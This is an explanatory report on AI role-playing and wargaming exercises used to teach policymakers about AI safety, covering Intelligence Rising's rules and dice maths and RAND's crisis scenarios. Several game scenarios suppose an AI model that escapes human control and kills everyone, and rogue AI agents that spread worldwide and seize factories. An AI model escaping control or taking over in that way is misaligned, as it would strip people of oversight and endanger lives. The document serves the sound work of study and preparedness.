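# Role-playing games as a way to raise awareness of AI safety and ethics among policymakers and the public

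## What AI role-playing exercises are and where they came from

An AI role-playing exercise is a session in which people take assigned roles, such as a president or the head of an AI company, make decisions in a scenario about AI and see the consequences. The scenario is a written description of the starting situation, including assumptions about technology and politics. Think tanks, universities, charities and AI companies run these sessions for officials, executives, researchers and students, usually over a few hours. Some organisers want to teach, some want to explore what might happen, and many want to warn people about the risks of AI.

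TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (Billy Perrigo, August 2025) describes a session in Paris where twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI development. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the American team blocked all exports of computer chips to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, said this made China more likely to invade Taiwan, home of the most advanced chip factories. Research breakthroughs then made human-level AI achievable in 2027, but no team had put any resources into safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and that working together was their best chance, but nobody trusted the others enough to slow down. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being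 sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

### The parts of an exercise

Gruetzemacher was the facilitator, the person who runs the session and usually adjudicates, meaning they decide what happens as a result of the players' actions. Facilitators adjudicate using their own judgement, written rules, dice or a computer model, and often combine these.

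A tabletop exercise is a role-playing exercise that lasts a few hours and takes place through discussion, around a table or online. A megagame is larger, with dozens of players in several teams all negotiating at the same time. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences held a three-hour megagame for thirty students, lecturers and other staff on 3 December 2024. Five teams played world powers and technology companies. Two other players, who belonged to no team, played an environmental activist and an investigative journalist looking for shady deals to expose.

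After play, the players step out of role and examine what happened in a debrief. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early AI role-plays in which the facilitator used the debrief to reveal whatever had stayed secret. Players then judged how well they had served their role's goals and recorded any outcome they thought the facilitator had got wrong. The debrief was especially important in Red Horizon, a crisis exercise held at Harvard in 2018. According to Harvard's Davis Center, the American team faced an AI emergency and disarmed the last of its own nuclear weapons with about five seconds to spare. The Chinese, Russian and NATO teams had spent the afternoon negotiating and noticed nothing. Without the debrief, they would have gone home without knowing that AI had nearly started a simulated nuclear war.

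AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Such harm ranges from the extreme, as at the end of the Paris game, to the more ordinary, such as a criminal using a public model to empty bank accounts. AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use AI, including fairness, privacy, accountability and the distribution of power. Many of its questions concern systems already in use, such as whether a program that screens job applications treats men and women alike.

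Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions differ. Perrigo defines it more strictly, as a system that does almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. The designers of Intelligence Rising prefer the term "radically transformative" AI, which they define as AI that changes society so broadly and extremely that nobody could in practice reverse the change.

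In a race dynamic, rivals cut back on safety because each fears that the others will get ahead. This can happen even if none of them is reckless by temperament. The Paris players all heard the facilitator's warning, but each team had a reason to ignore it as long as it expected the other teams to ignore it too.

### From the Prussian army to AI companies

AI role-playing exercises descend from military wargames. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, calls the Prussian Kriegsspiel ("war game") of 1824 the first professional wargame. Its inventor, Lieutenant Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, demonstrated it that year to a group of generals. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019) quotes the reaction of Karl von Müffling, chief of the general staff: "This is not a game, it is a school for war!" Within weeks, Müffling obtained a royal edict requiring every regiment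 to buy the rules and equipment and to play regularly in winter.

German officers later adopted free Kriegsspiel, a looser form in which an umpire's judgement replaced most of the rules. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* (2017) reports that players rarely challenged the early umpires, who had fought in the campaigns of the 1860s and 1870s, but that their successors had less authority. An umpire might also feel obliged to give way to a player who outranked him. AI facilitators are all in the position of these later umpires, because nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI and their players may include ministers.

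During the Cold War, researchers adapted the method from battles to politics. In the mid-1950s, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, ran games in which specialists played governments and had to bargain as well as threaten. In 1964, senior US officials took part in Sigma II, a Pentagon game about Vietnam in which bombing North Vietnam failed to end the war. The US government began sustained bombing the following year.

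Business schools, medical schools and politics departments also adopted role-play, but people who studied the future of AI came to it late. In July 2017, three researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin, played the first AI strategy role-play at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge centre where Avin worked, says only that the game "did not end well". Avin then surveyed ways of thinking about AI's future, from novels and films to expert polls and trend lines. The survey, reissued as the book chapter *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), found hobbyists' games about robot uprisings but an "unmet need" for realistic role-plays.

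Over two years, Avin and others ran more than thirty free-form role-playing sessions, each with three to seventy people. Players chose their own roles and could try anything they had time for. They were advised to be realistic but not timid, so about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. Nearly everything that followed depended on the facilitator's own understanding of the world. Avin and colleagues concluded that this freedom let players explore many different scenarios but made it hard to see patterns across them. In 2019 they moved to a more rigid tabletop game, Intelligence Rising.

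Governments soon began running similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a series of scenario exercises on AGI in the White House Situation Room. In these exercises, the details of which are classified, officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other.

By 2026 the method had spread well beyond a few academics. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) is an after-action report (an account of what players said and did, and what the organisers conclude from it) on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives played through a Taiwan crisis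 and had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately gaming out the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which may or may not involve playing roles. Anthropic declined to comment.

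### Four aims that organisers mix

People run these exercises to teach players, explore possible futures, rehearse a response or persuade, and usually for more than one of these reasons. CSER gives Intelligence Rising three functions: to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how the players think. A single four-hour session is therefore meant to persuade, teach and serve as research. Companies use their exercises to rehearse their response to a disaster, but Curi also reported that the planning centres on educating members of Congress, and that executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe.

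The mixture of aims matters because each has to be tested differently. If the aim is teaching, players should come away with new knowledge or skills. Checking this requires at least a before-and-after survey, and preferably a control group of comparable people who spent the same hours on a lecture or a reading. Avin and colleagues found that most players wanted to play again, which is encouraging for the organisers but is little evidence that the players learned anything.

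Exploration succeeds when a session turns up a possibility that the organisers had missed and that experts still consider sound when they check it later. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, lists tabletop exercises among the sources for *AI 2040*, its 2026 plan for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Each session is only one sample, however, because a bolder player might produce a different future from the same scenario. One player wrote in *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX* that the Chinese side had been too timid in one game, and wanted to play again to see whether bargaining hard from the start would win.

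Some evidence suggests that role-play can help with foresight. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong, who asked people to forecast what the parties to a conflict would decide. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real decisions. Researchers could check those forecasts against real outcomes, but they can't do the same for the Paris game because a race to AGI has no outcome yet.

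Rehearsal is for the people who will have to act. It has worked if they discover a gap, such as a power that no agency holds or a decision that two offices each expect the other to make, and then close it. Its success therefore depends partly on who is invited. A former official can learn plenty from a rehearsal but will not be in office to act in a real crisis.

An exercise meant to persuade succeeds when players leave closer to the organiser's view. Gruetzemacher has been open about this aim. He told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong, and in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) he said he would like to bring the game to the Trump administration to help it realise that developing AI responsibly takes some coordination. There is nothing underhand in this, but an exercise can persuade just as well when its message is false.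 Perrigo pointed out that the rules of Intelligence Rising incorporate its designers' own view that very powerful AI is a few years off and probably dangerous.

Perrigo wrote that the moderators of the Paris session had achieved their goal of communicating urgency, though he reported no measure of what the players believed before or after. The session was limited as exploration because it was a single run under contested assumptions, and as rehearsal because the wrong people took part. These aims can also conflict. An ending that reliably goes badly is useful to an organiser who wants to alarm people, but one who wants to explore should worry if every game ends the same way. Unlike the Paris session, Sigma II worked well as exploration, since its pessimistic result about bombing proved right, but the government bombed anyway.

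### Which subjects suit role-play

Avin and colleagues, citing the policy scholar Edward Parson, write that role-play is most appropriate when the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, when the options open to them are ambiguous or poorly known, and when many complex organisations may have to work together. They add two conditions from Armstrong, a specialist in forecasting, which are that large changes should be likely and that the decision-makers should be in conflict. When only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from the past instead.

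Competition over advanced AI easily meets the condition of interacting decisions. Whether an export ban slows a rival or provokes it depends on what the rival does next, which is what went wrong in Paris. The competition also involves much conflict between states, between companies, and between companies and those who would regulate them.

The policy options for AI are unclear, and a briefing paper cannot easily clarify them. Proposals before the US Congress in autumn 2026 ranged from a pause or an outright ban to a compulsory kill switch, and Curi noted that experts doubt whether anyone could switch off every AI system. AI also suits role-play because it involves many organisations. Sullivan's meetings alone brought in four departments and two other offices from one government. The games reflect this less well, because an exercise for a dozen players has to represent a whole state with two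 or three people, who will agree far more readily than the Pentagon and the State Department would.

Large change is the most disputed condition. In 2020 Avin and colleagues conceded that their game assumed fairly rapid progress, partly for drama, and that experts disagreed about this assumption. They told players so in every debrief. The assumption looks much less unusual now. In October 2026, many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major AI incident within six to twelve months.

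Only some questions in AI ethics fit these conditions well. Whether a hiring program discriminates is largely a matter of measurement, and one company with the right data can find out without a role-play. Role-play is much better suited to the question of who should answer for the harm when the employer, the software firm and the regulator each blame another. Parson and Armstrong were asking when role-play helps people to understand or predict decisions, so a good fit with their conditions supports using it to explore and, with the right players, to rehearse. That does not show whether players will learn more than they would from a good lecture.

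## How a strategy game about AI development works

Intelligence Rising, the game that ended in catastrophe in Paris, began as improvisation, and its designers gradually added teams, dice and ways to win. They have explained the purpose of many of these rules, so the game is a good example of how an organiser can turn a worry about AI into a decision that players have to make.

In the early free-form sessions, the facilitator sometimes met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to work out a role and the questions the player wanted to explore. Each session covered 4 to 16 years in four to eight turns. Avin and colleagues describe one with only three players, who played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By the game's final year, 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but most people were content because they had a universal basic income and other social services. China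 was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Somebody had built AGI, and people's confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. A different facilitator could easily have decided that the same moves led to a different outcome.

In September 2019 the designers built a structured version with far fewer roles at a five-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute. Free-form players had taken parts in health ministries, weapons firms, campaign groups and the United Nations. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had very little to do and seldom changed the outcome. The structured game therefore has four teams, which play the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. The companies were Alphabet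 (Google's parent) and Tencent at first, and Microsoft or Baidu in some later games.

In the 2019 version, each state team consisted of a president and a defence chief, and each company team of a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory. The designers wanted to see how far a state would go in paying for damage caused by its national champion, and how a company would divide its effort between risky basic research and products that make money now. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that the smaller cast is a limitation, because every player has a powerful role and nobody represents the people who have to live with the decisions.

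### What a team does in a turn

Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing the others' moves, and the facilitator resolves them all at once. Each team must therefore decide whether to keep its promises before it sees whether its rivals have kept theirs.

During part of each turn, a team can take up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a tax, a blockade or a hacking operation. The limit makes attention scarce, as it is for a real government. A president who uses one action on the coming election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety that turn, however much the player cares about it.

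Teams spend the rest of the turn on research. Each team divides its "talent" among projects. Talent at first meant researchers, and later also covered data and computing power. Avin and colleagues added it to create competition and scarcity. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, a team has to assign all of its talent every turn. A team can therefore slow down only by moving talent from the most advanced research to something else, such as a product or a safety project.

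Four numbers track what a team can do outside the laboratory:

- Hard power is military force.
- Soft power is influence, which a team can use to shape public opinion, pass laws or attract researchers.
- Cyber power serves for both hacking and defence against it.
- The budget buys talent or strengthens the other three.

When a player announces an action, such as a raid on a rival's servers, the facilitator can use these numbers to judge it instead of relying on intuition. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success.

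Teams can also hide what they are doing. At least one of a team's two policy actions must be public, but the other can be secret, and so can the team's research. The facilitator resolves secret moves privately. A company can therefore publicly sign a treaty against dangerous research while secretly continuing that research. The designers wanted players to weigh when to publish and when to conceal, and to find out how they behave when they only suspect that a rival is hiding something.

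Some facilitators also test agreements by asking each team in secret, after the treaty is signed, whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the signatories put a lot of effort into verification. This rewards players who argue over the dull details of inspection, which hurried teams are likely to skip.

Other rules represent domestic politics. The United States holds an election every two turns, and the facilitator decides the result with dice after considering the economy, unrest and any foreign interference. An American team that wants to nationalise a company may need an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or may have to beat the company in a contest of soft power that represents a court case. The Chinese team can nationalise its companies more easily. These rules keep a president from acting like an absolute ruler, but they also reflect the designers' judgements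 about how the two countries work.

### Why players keep climbing the technology tree

The technology tree is a chart of possible AI advances in which each one unlocks the next. Avin and colleagues designed the first tree as a web of technologies with products and capabilities attached. The online version reduced it to two lanes, one for systems that model language and the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

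Cards attached to the tree show what a team gains. In the slides' examples for the first language level, a research paper on a general language model adds one unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. The talent card matters most because a team that makes an early advance has more dice for the next one. A team that falls behind can see the gap widening and has a reason to hurry.

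At the fourth and highest level, the tree leads to two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, a broad range of specialised systems that together can do what an AGI could.

The online version also attached "concerns" to AI applications, which are harmful side effects that players can spend actions to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set the pace so that companies would create concerns faster than governments dealt with them, unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight. Someone playing the American government is supposed to notice that they are always dealing with harms from the last generation of technology while companies build the next one.

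Unsolved concerns lower global stability, a score out of ten that starts at seven. The score can fall even while a company gets richer each turn. A single score is crude, but it gives every team a visible common interest. An earlier version of the game had a similar measure called "world chaos", which also covered the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

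The game moved quickly partly for drama. The designers also wanted players to leave thinking that AI might advance sooner than they had assumed, and a game that ran to 2080 would need a political world nobody could recognise. The timetable was faster than Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves had expected, but they later found, to their chagrin, that it had been surprisingly close to reality.

### Winning alone and losing together

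The online version added formal victory conditions. According to the players' slides, a team wins if one of its four numbers stays three higher than the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or anyone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

Because of the full-turn delay, a team that builds up a large lead in cyber power does not win immediately. Its rivals see the lead and have one turn to catch up, bargain or attack. This reproduces a fear common in discussions of AI and security, that a state about to fall permanently behind may strike first.

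Players can lose together, but the slides list no shared victory. They can still negotiate a good ending, and some do, but a cooperative player has to value that ending more than winning under the rules. The risk of a bad ending also rises with the number of teams that deploy transformative AI on the last turn, because each team rolls separately for safety and one unsafe system ruins the result for everyone. If two systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 64%.

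### One turn in numbers

Suppose that Alphabet and Tencent each have four units of talent and want the same breakthrough. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit it assigned. In the slides, a 5 or 6 is a success, and this example assumes for simplicity that one success is enough for the breakthrough. The example combines rules from two versions of the game, so it doesn't describe a real turn.

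Each die fails two times out of three. The chance that *n* dice all fail is (2/3)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. This chance is 1 − 16/81, or about 80%, with four dice and 1 − 8/27, or about 70%, with three. A company with four dice that moves one unit of talent to safety research therefore lowers its chance of a breakthrough by about 10 percentage points and gets one die for safety, with a one in three chance of success.

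The table shows how this affects the competition from Alphabet's point of view. Because of rounding, the four breakthrough columns do not always add up to 100%.

| Units moved to safety | Only Alphabet succeeds | Only Tencent succeeds | Both succeed | Neither succeeds | At least one safety success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16% | 16% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| One by Alphabet | 14% | 24% | 56% | 6% | 33% |
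| One by each company | 21% | 21% | 50% | 9% | 56% |

If Alphabet alone makes the sacrifice, the chance that Tencent gets ahead rises from 16% to 24%. If both companies make it, neither has an advantage and there is a better than even chance of some progress on safety. Both might well prefer this to an all-out race. But whatever Tencent chooses, Alphabet does about 10 points better relative to Tencent by keeping all four units on the breakthrough, and the same is true for Tencent. If each company cares mainly about its position, both put everything into the breakthrough and neither works on safety.

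An agreement could fix this if each company could check what the other was doing, but secrecy makes that difficult. Suppose they agree to move one unit each, and Alphabet thinks there is a 50% chance that Tencent is cheating. Then Tencent announces a breakthrough. A cheating company would have succeeded 80% of the time and an honest one 70% of the time, so Alphabet should raise its estimate to only about 53%. A game lasts four to six rounds, which is far too few to detect cheating from results like these. The players need inspections, espionage or trust, and the first two use up scarce policy actions.

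The disadvantage of restraint also grows over a game. If a company needed one successful turn at each of the tree's four levels and had five turns, it would reach the top 74% of the time with four dice per turn and 54% of the time with three. That gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 10 in a single turn. These figures leave out the extra talent that early success can bring, which would help the faster company further. A fifth die would raise its chance of success in a turn to 87%.

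The shared loss condition, however, gives players a reason to do safety research. A company that expects to build transformative AI doesn't want it to kill everyone, and making that less likely may be worth giving up 10 points. But safety research can protect every team, including those that contributed nothing, whereas the breakthrough helps its owner. The player also loses the points immediately, while the benefit may not appear until the last roll of the game. Even a player who understands all this may put off safety research until the next turn.

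### A full game, as its players remembered it

Gruetzemacher and three of the five players published their recollections of one online game, which shows how these rules interact over several turns. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. China's player had played before and expected the others to be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safely, so this player came planning to appear cooperative while quietly building up cyber power. China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four, so a decisive lead was within reach.

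The Americans wanted an international institution that would speed up safety research and stop the development of more capable AI. After about six years of game time, all four teams had accepted the Singapore Agreement, which they named for the chat channel where they had negotiated it. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and safety research would be public. The teams had stopped their own development, but Gruetzemacher then pointed out that companies outside the agreement, which no player controlled, were still advancing.

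The agreement also lacked a line from an early draft that committed China to stop hacking and give up a point of cyber power. When the Americans asked China's player to quickly post a revised text, the player left that line out, and nobody on the American side noticed before signing.

China's cyber power kept growing until China threatened to win the game. In response, one of the American players agreed to overlook Alphabet's development of an autonomous cyber weapon, which would breach the agreement the United States had led. Alphabet's player reasoned that if somebody was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet, which had the most talent and had done the most safety research. So instead of the weapon, Alphabet worked on human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI.

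Alphabet did this in the open because its player, who had wanted to keep it secret, had not fully understood how secret actions worked. The Americans had already used both their actions for the turn and could not intervene. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, spending three points of hard power and seven of cyber power, and presented the attack as a defence of the treaty. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, which failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber forces were too widely distributed for this to stop them. China then spent years checking the safety of a CAIS system, passed the final roll on a ten-sided die, and used the system to establish communist rule over the world.

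The American player who had approved the breach found it unnerving how easily a small chance of winning had outweighed a sincere wish to cooperate. The player realised too late that another team's victory would have been better than a disaster for everyone, and wanted a version of the game with a victory that all teams could share. They said the game had given them a visceral sense, for the first time, that everything might depend on a couple of panicked minutes. China's player concluded that people who are open about their good intentions can lose badly to an opponent who is not.

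These recollections are good evidence of how the game felt to play, but weaker evidence about the real world. The players came from a programme for people interested in AI safety, so they needed little persuading that the subject mattered. The final crisis began partly because one player misunderstood a rule. Gruetzemacher thought Alphabet would more plausibly have worked in secret, and China's player doubted that real politicians would recognise an AGI project so quickly or that a few individuals could have so much control. An American player admitted to switching between imitating a real administration and acting like an altruist who had infiltrated it.

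### Later versions and a charity to run them

That game took place over video and text chat. The designers began testing an online version in April 2020, using Google Slides for the game materials and Discord, a chat service, for negotiations. This let them keep playing during the pandemic and reach groups abroad. When in-person sessions resumed in 2022, players still viewed the materials on laptops and phones, but facilitators found them more engaged and inventive than they had been online, where some answered email. Facilitators could also follow events better in one room than across many private calls.

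A standard session takes four hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work", though an abridged game of about three hours exists. This length is a serious obstacle if the intended player is a minister. CSER lists other formats, including an educational board game and free-form role-plays for large groups. One player posted a home-made variant, *agi development role playing game*, for 8 to 20 people. It adds a team for the AI alignment community and gives each group secret goals and weaknesses. Each round allows one private action and two public ones, and the organisers decide what happens next without using a technology tree.

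In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to Intelligence Rising to reflect the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Players in government roles had often struggled to invent useful regulations on the spot. Prepared options should make that easier, although they may also make players less likely to think of something new. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left sessions with the policy tree out of their review of 43 games, so their published lessons come from the older rules.

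In 2024, the designers and other contributors transferred the rights to the game to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity. The Charity Commission's *Governing document TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* gives its registration date as 7 November 2022 and its purpose as educating the public, "particularly current and future decision makers", about the effects and governance of transformative technologies. Avin is one of the three trustees named in the charity's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024).

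It is a small organisation but has been growing. The Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* shows an income of about £232,000 in its first accounting period, which lasted 18 months, and about £307,000 in the year to April 2025, roughly double the earlier annual rate. The organisation spent about £220,000 in the later year.

The charity has also moved beyond the race to AGI, working with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to design Science 2030, a role-playing game about how AI may change scientific research and society. In their paper *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues explain that science suits a game because policymakers, funders, academics and company laboratories depend on one another but have different incentives, timetables and ethical standards. They argue that a game forces people to deal with the messiness of human decisions in a way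 that forecasts and written scenarios do not. They base this argument on the design of games. Google DeepMind also develops AI for science, so it has an obvious interest in which futures the players consider.

On 2 June 2026, Google DeepMind and the charity presented Science 2030 at the SXSW London festival with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. The festival programme for *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes a simulation for testing the next five years of AI in science against conflicting timetables, incentives and priorities. The public session lasted 40 minutes and the audience looked for emerging developments together, so it was a demonstration rather than a full game.

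People from governments have played Intelligence Rising, at least as individuals. Brammer and colleagues count more than 250 participants from "governments, tech firms, think tanks and beyond", but do not say how many were officials or how senior they were. It is much less clear whether any government has arranged a session for its own staff. The clients for the 43 games included AI companies, insurers, universities and think tanks. None is identified as a government body, but three are listed only as "other". The Charity Commission lists no income from government contracts or grants for either accounting period. A government could still have had a free session, since the facilitators ran about half of the games without charge.

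## Short crisis exercises for officials

Gruetzemacher's team never got Intelligence Rising below about three hours. RAND runs an AI exercise for officials in two hours by leaving out most of the game mechanics, including the technology tree and rival teams. Players sit in one meeting, hear about a crisis and decide what to advise the president.

RAND calls these sessions "Day After AGI" exercises. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the US government will deal with AGI's effects mainly through policies made in advance, because those effects could be so large and are so hard to foresee in detail. They expect it to make policy in response to crises instead. Officials can still prepare by working out what they would need to know in a crisis, what tools they would use, and which plans they would want already written.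 RAND had used the format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995, according to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*.

### Two hours and two turns

Ten to sixteen people take part, and none has to prepare. In the sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. The facilitator played the national security adviser, who had called the meeting. The role-play is light. Someone representing the Treasury, for example, should argue from its responsibilities but doesn't have to imitate any real Treasury secretary.

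RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are now. An expert opens the first turn by briefing the players and answering their questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the options that their imaginary staffs have drafted, and what might follow from each. In the second turn the situation gets worse or changes unexpectedly, and the players advise the president again. At the end the facilitator asks what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to identify what somebody could have done to prevent it.

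RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the players' first decisions don't alter the second turn. The drawback is that players never find out whether their plan would have worked, whereas a president who provokes China in Intelligence Rising has to deal with the consequences. But the fixed script lets RAND give almost the same crisis to one group after another and look for what the groups have in common, which Avin and colleagues had found hard to do with free-form games.

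A notetaker records the questions that players get stuck on, the capabilities and plans they ask for, and anything else the discussion implies would be useful. RAND analysts who watched the session later sort these notes into an after-action report. When a report lists something that players wanted, they may have asked for it, or an analyst may have inferred it from the conversation. Players also have no budget to keep to, so they can ask for everything at once.

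### The Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, players learn that a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering whether to take military action against the suspected countries and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

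Every group argued about who was behind the attack, because the right response depended on the answer. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI acting on its own, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players in all four groups wanted the government to get much better at tracing AI-enabled attacks.

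Meanwhile, they suggested steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of another attack pushed them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

The participants wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which systems those were, whether the government could switch them off, or how much a shutdown would harm the economy. To decide which infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors, which was too general to identify what was most at risk.

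The second turn takes place a week later. AI agents carried out the attack, and no human controls them. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group now wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care. All four considered cooperation with China vital, preferably through a back channel that the two governments had set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks the government needed to coordinate these measures.

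Two groups discussed the public's role. Some players thought civilians should help, even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, and neither group settled the question. Players who tried backcasting worried about how building shutdown switches into so many products would affect security and civil rights.

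Participants who recommended confronting China in the first turn learn in the second that China was not guilty. This is a memorable lesson about acting on a guess, but the exercise would have taught nearly the opposite if China had been guilty.

The requests are more useful than the ending because officials can check many of them. The morning after the exercise, an official can ask whether anyone has a list of systems to shut down, or a way to reach Chinese counterparts about a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues offer the lists of requests as candidates for research and investment. They also plan to run the scenario again with some of the requests granted, such as the ability to trace the attack quickly. That would test the requests better than listing them does, since players might get the capability they wanted and still be stuck.

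### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues categorize the players in each of the four sessions. They use "principals" to mean people who have held senior office, such as deputy secretary.

| Players | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
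| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government people and 33 were policy analysts. Eleven of the 17 played together in a session with no analysts. The other three sessions each had ten or more analysts and an average of two government people. A request that came up "in all exercises" therefore came mostly from analysts, some of them RAND's own staff. Reassuringly, the players in the all-government session wanted the same main things, including targeted shutdowns and the back channel to China.

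The current officials came from the departments of War (the Pentagon), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and the intelligence agencies. Most were civil servants in middle and senior positions, and a few came from the military. The breakdown combines current and former officials, so it doesn't show how many of the 17 could have acted on what they learned.

RAND first invited people whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then added agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, people others recommended, and policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find players with something to contribute, but it brings in few officials who have never thought about the subject, the group an organiser trying to raise awareness would most want to reach. Smith and colleagues also do not describe a before-and-after survey.

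### A Chinese moonshot, a pandemic and mass unemployment

RAND's other scenarios put pressure on different departments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a crisis that involves no attack. Players learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

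The players had no quick way of checking either claim, and they wanted the government to acquire one. They disagreed about what else to do. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or obstructing China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

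Everyone in these games heard the same briefing, so the disagreement must have come largely from how they judged the stakes. They may have brought those judgements with them or formed them during the discussion. Either way, presenting policymakers with the problem did not lead them to agree on one policy, which suggests that a vivid crisis may not be enough on its own to persuade participants to favour caution.

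*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus created with the help of AI, causing a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so even officials who doubt the AI part of the scenario could still support them.

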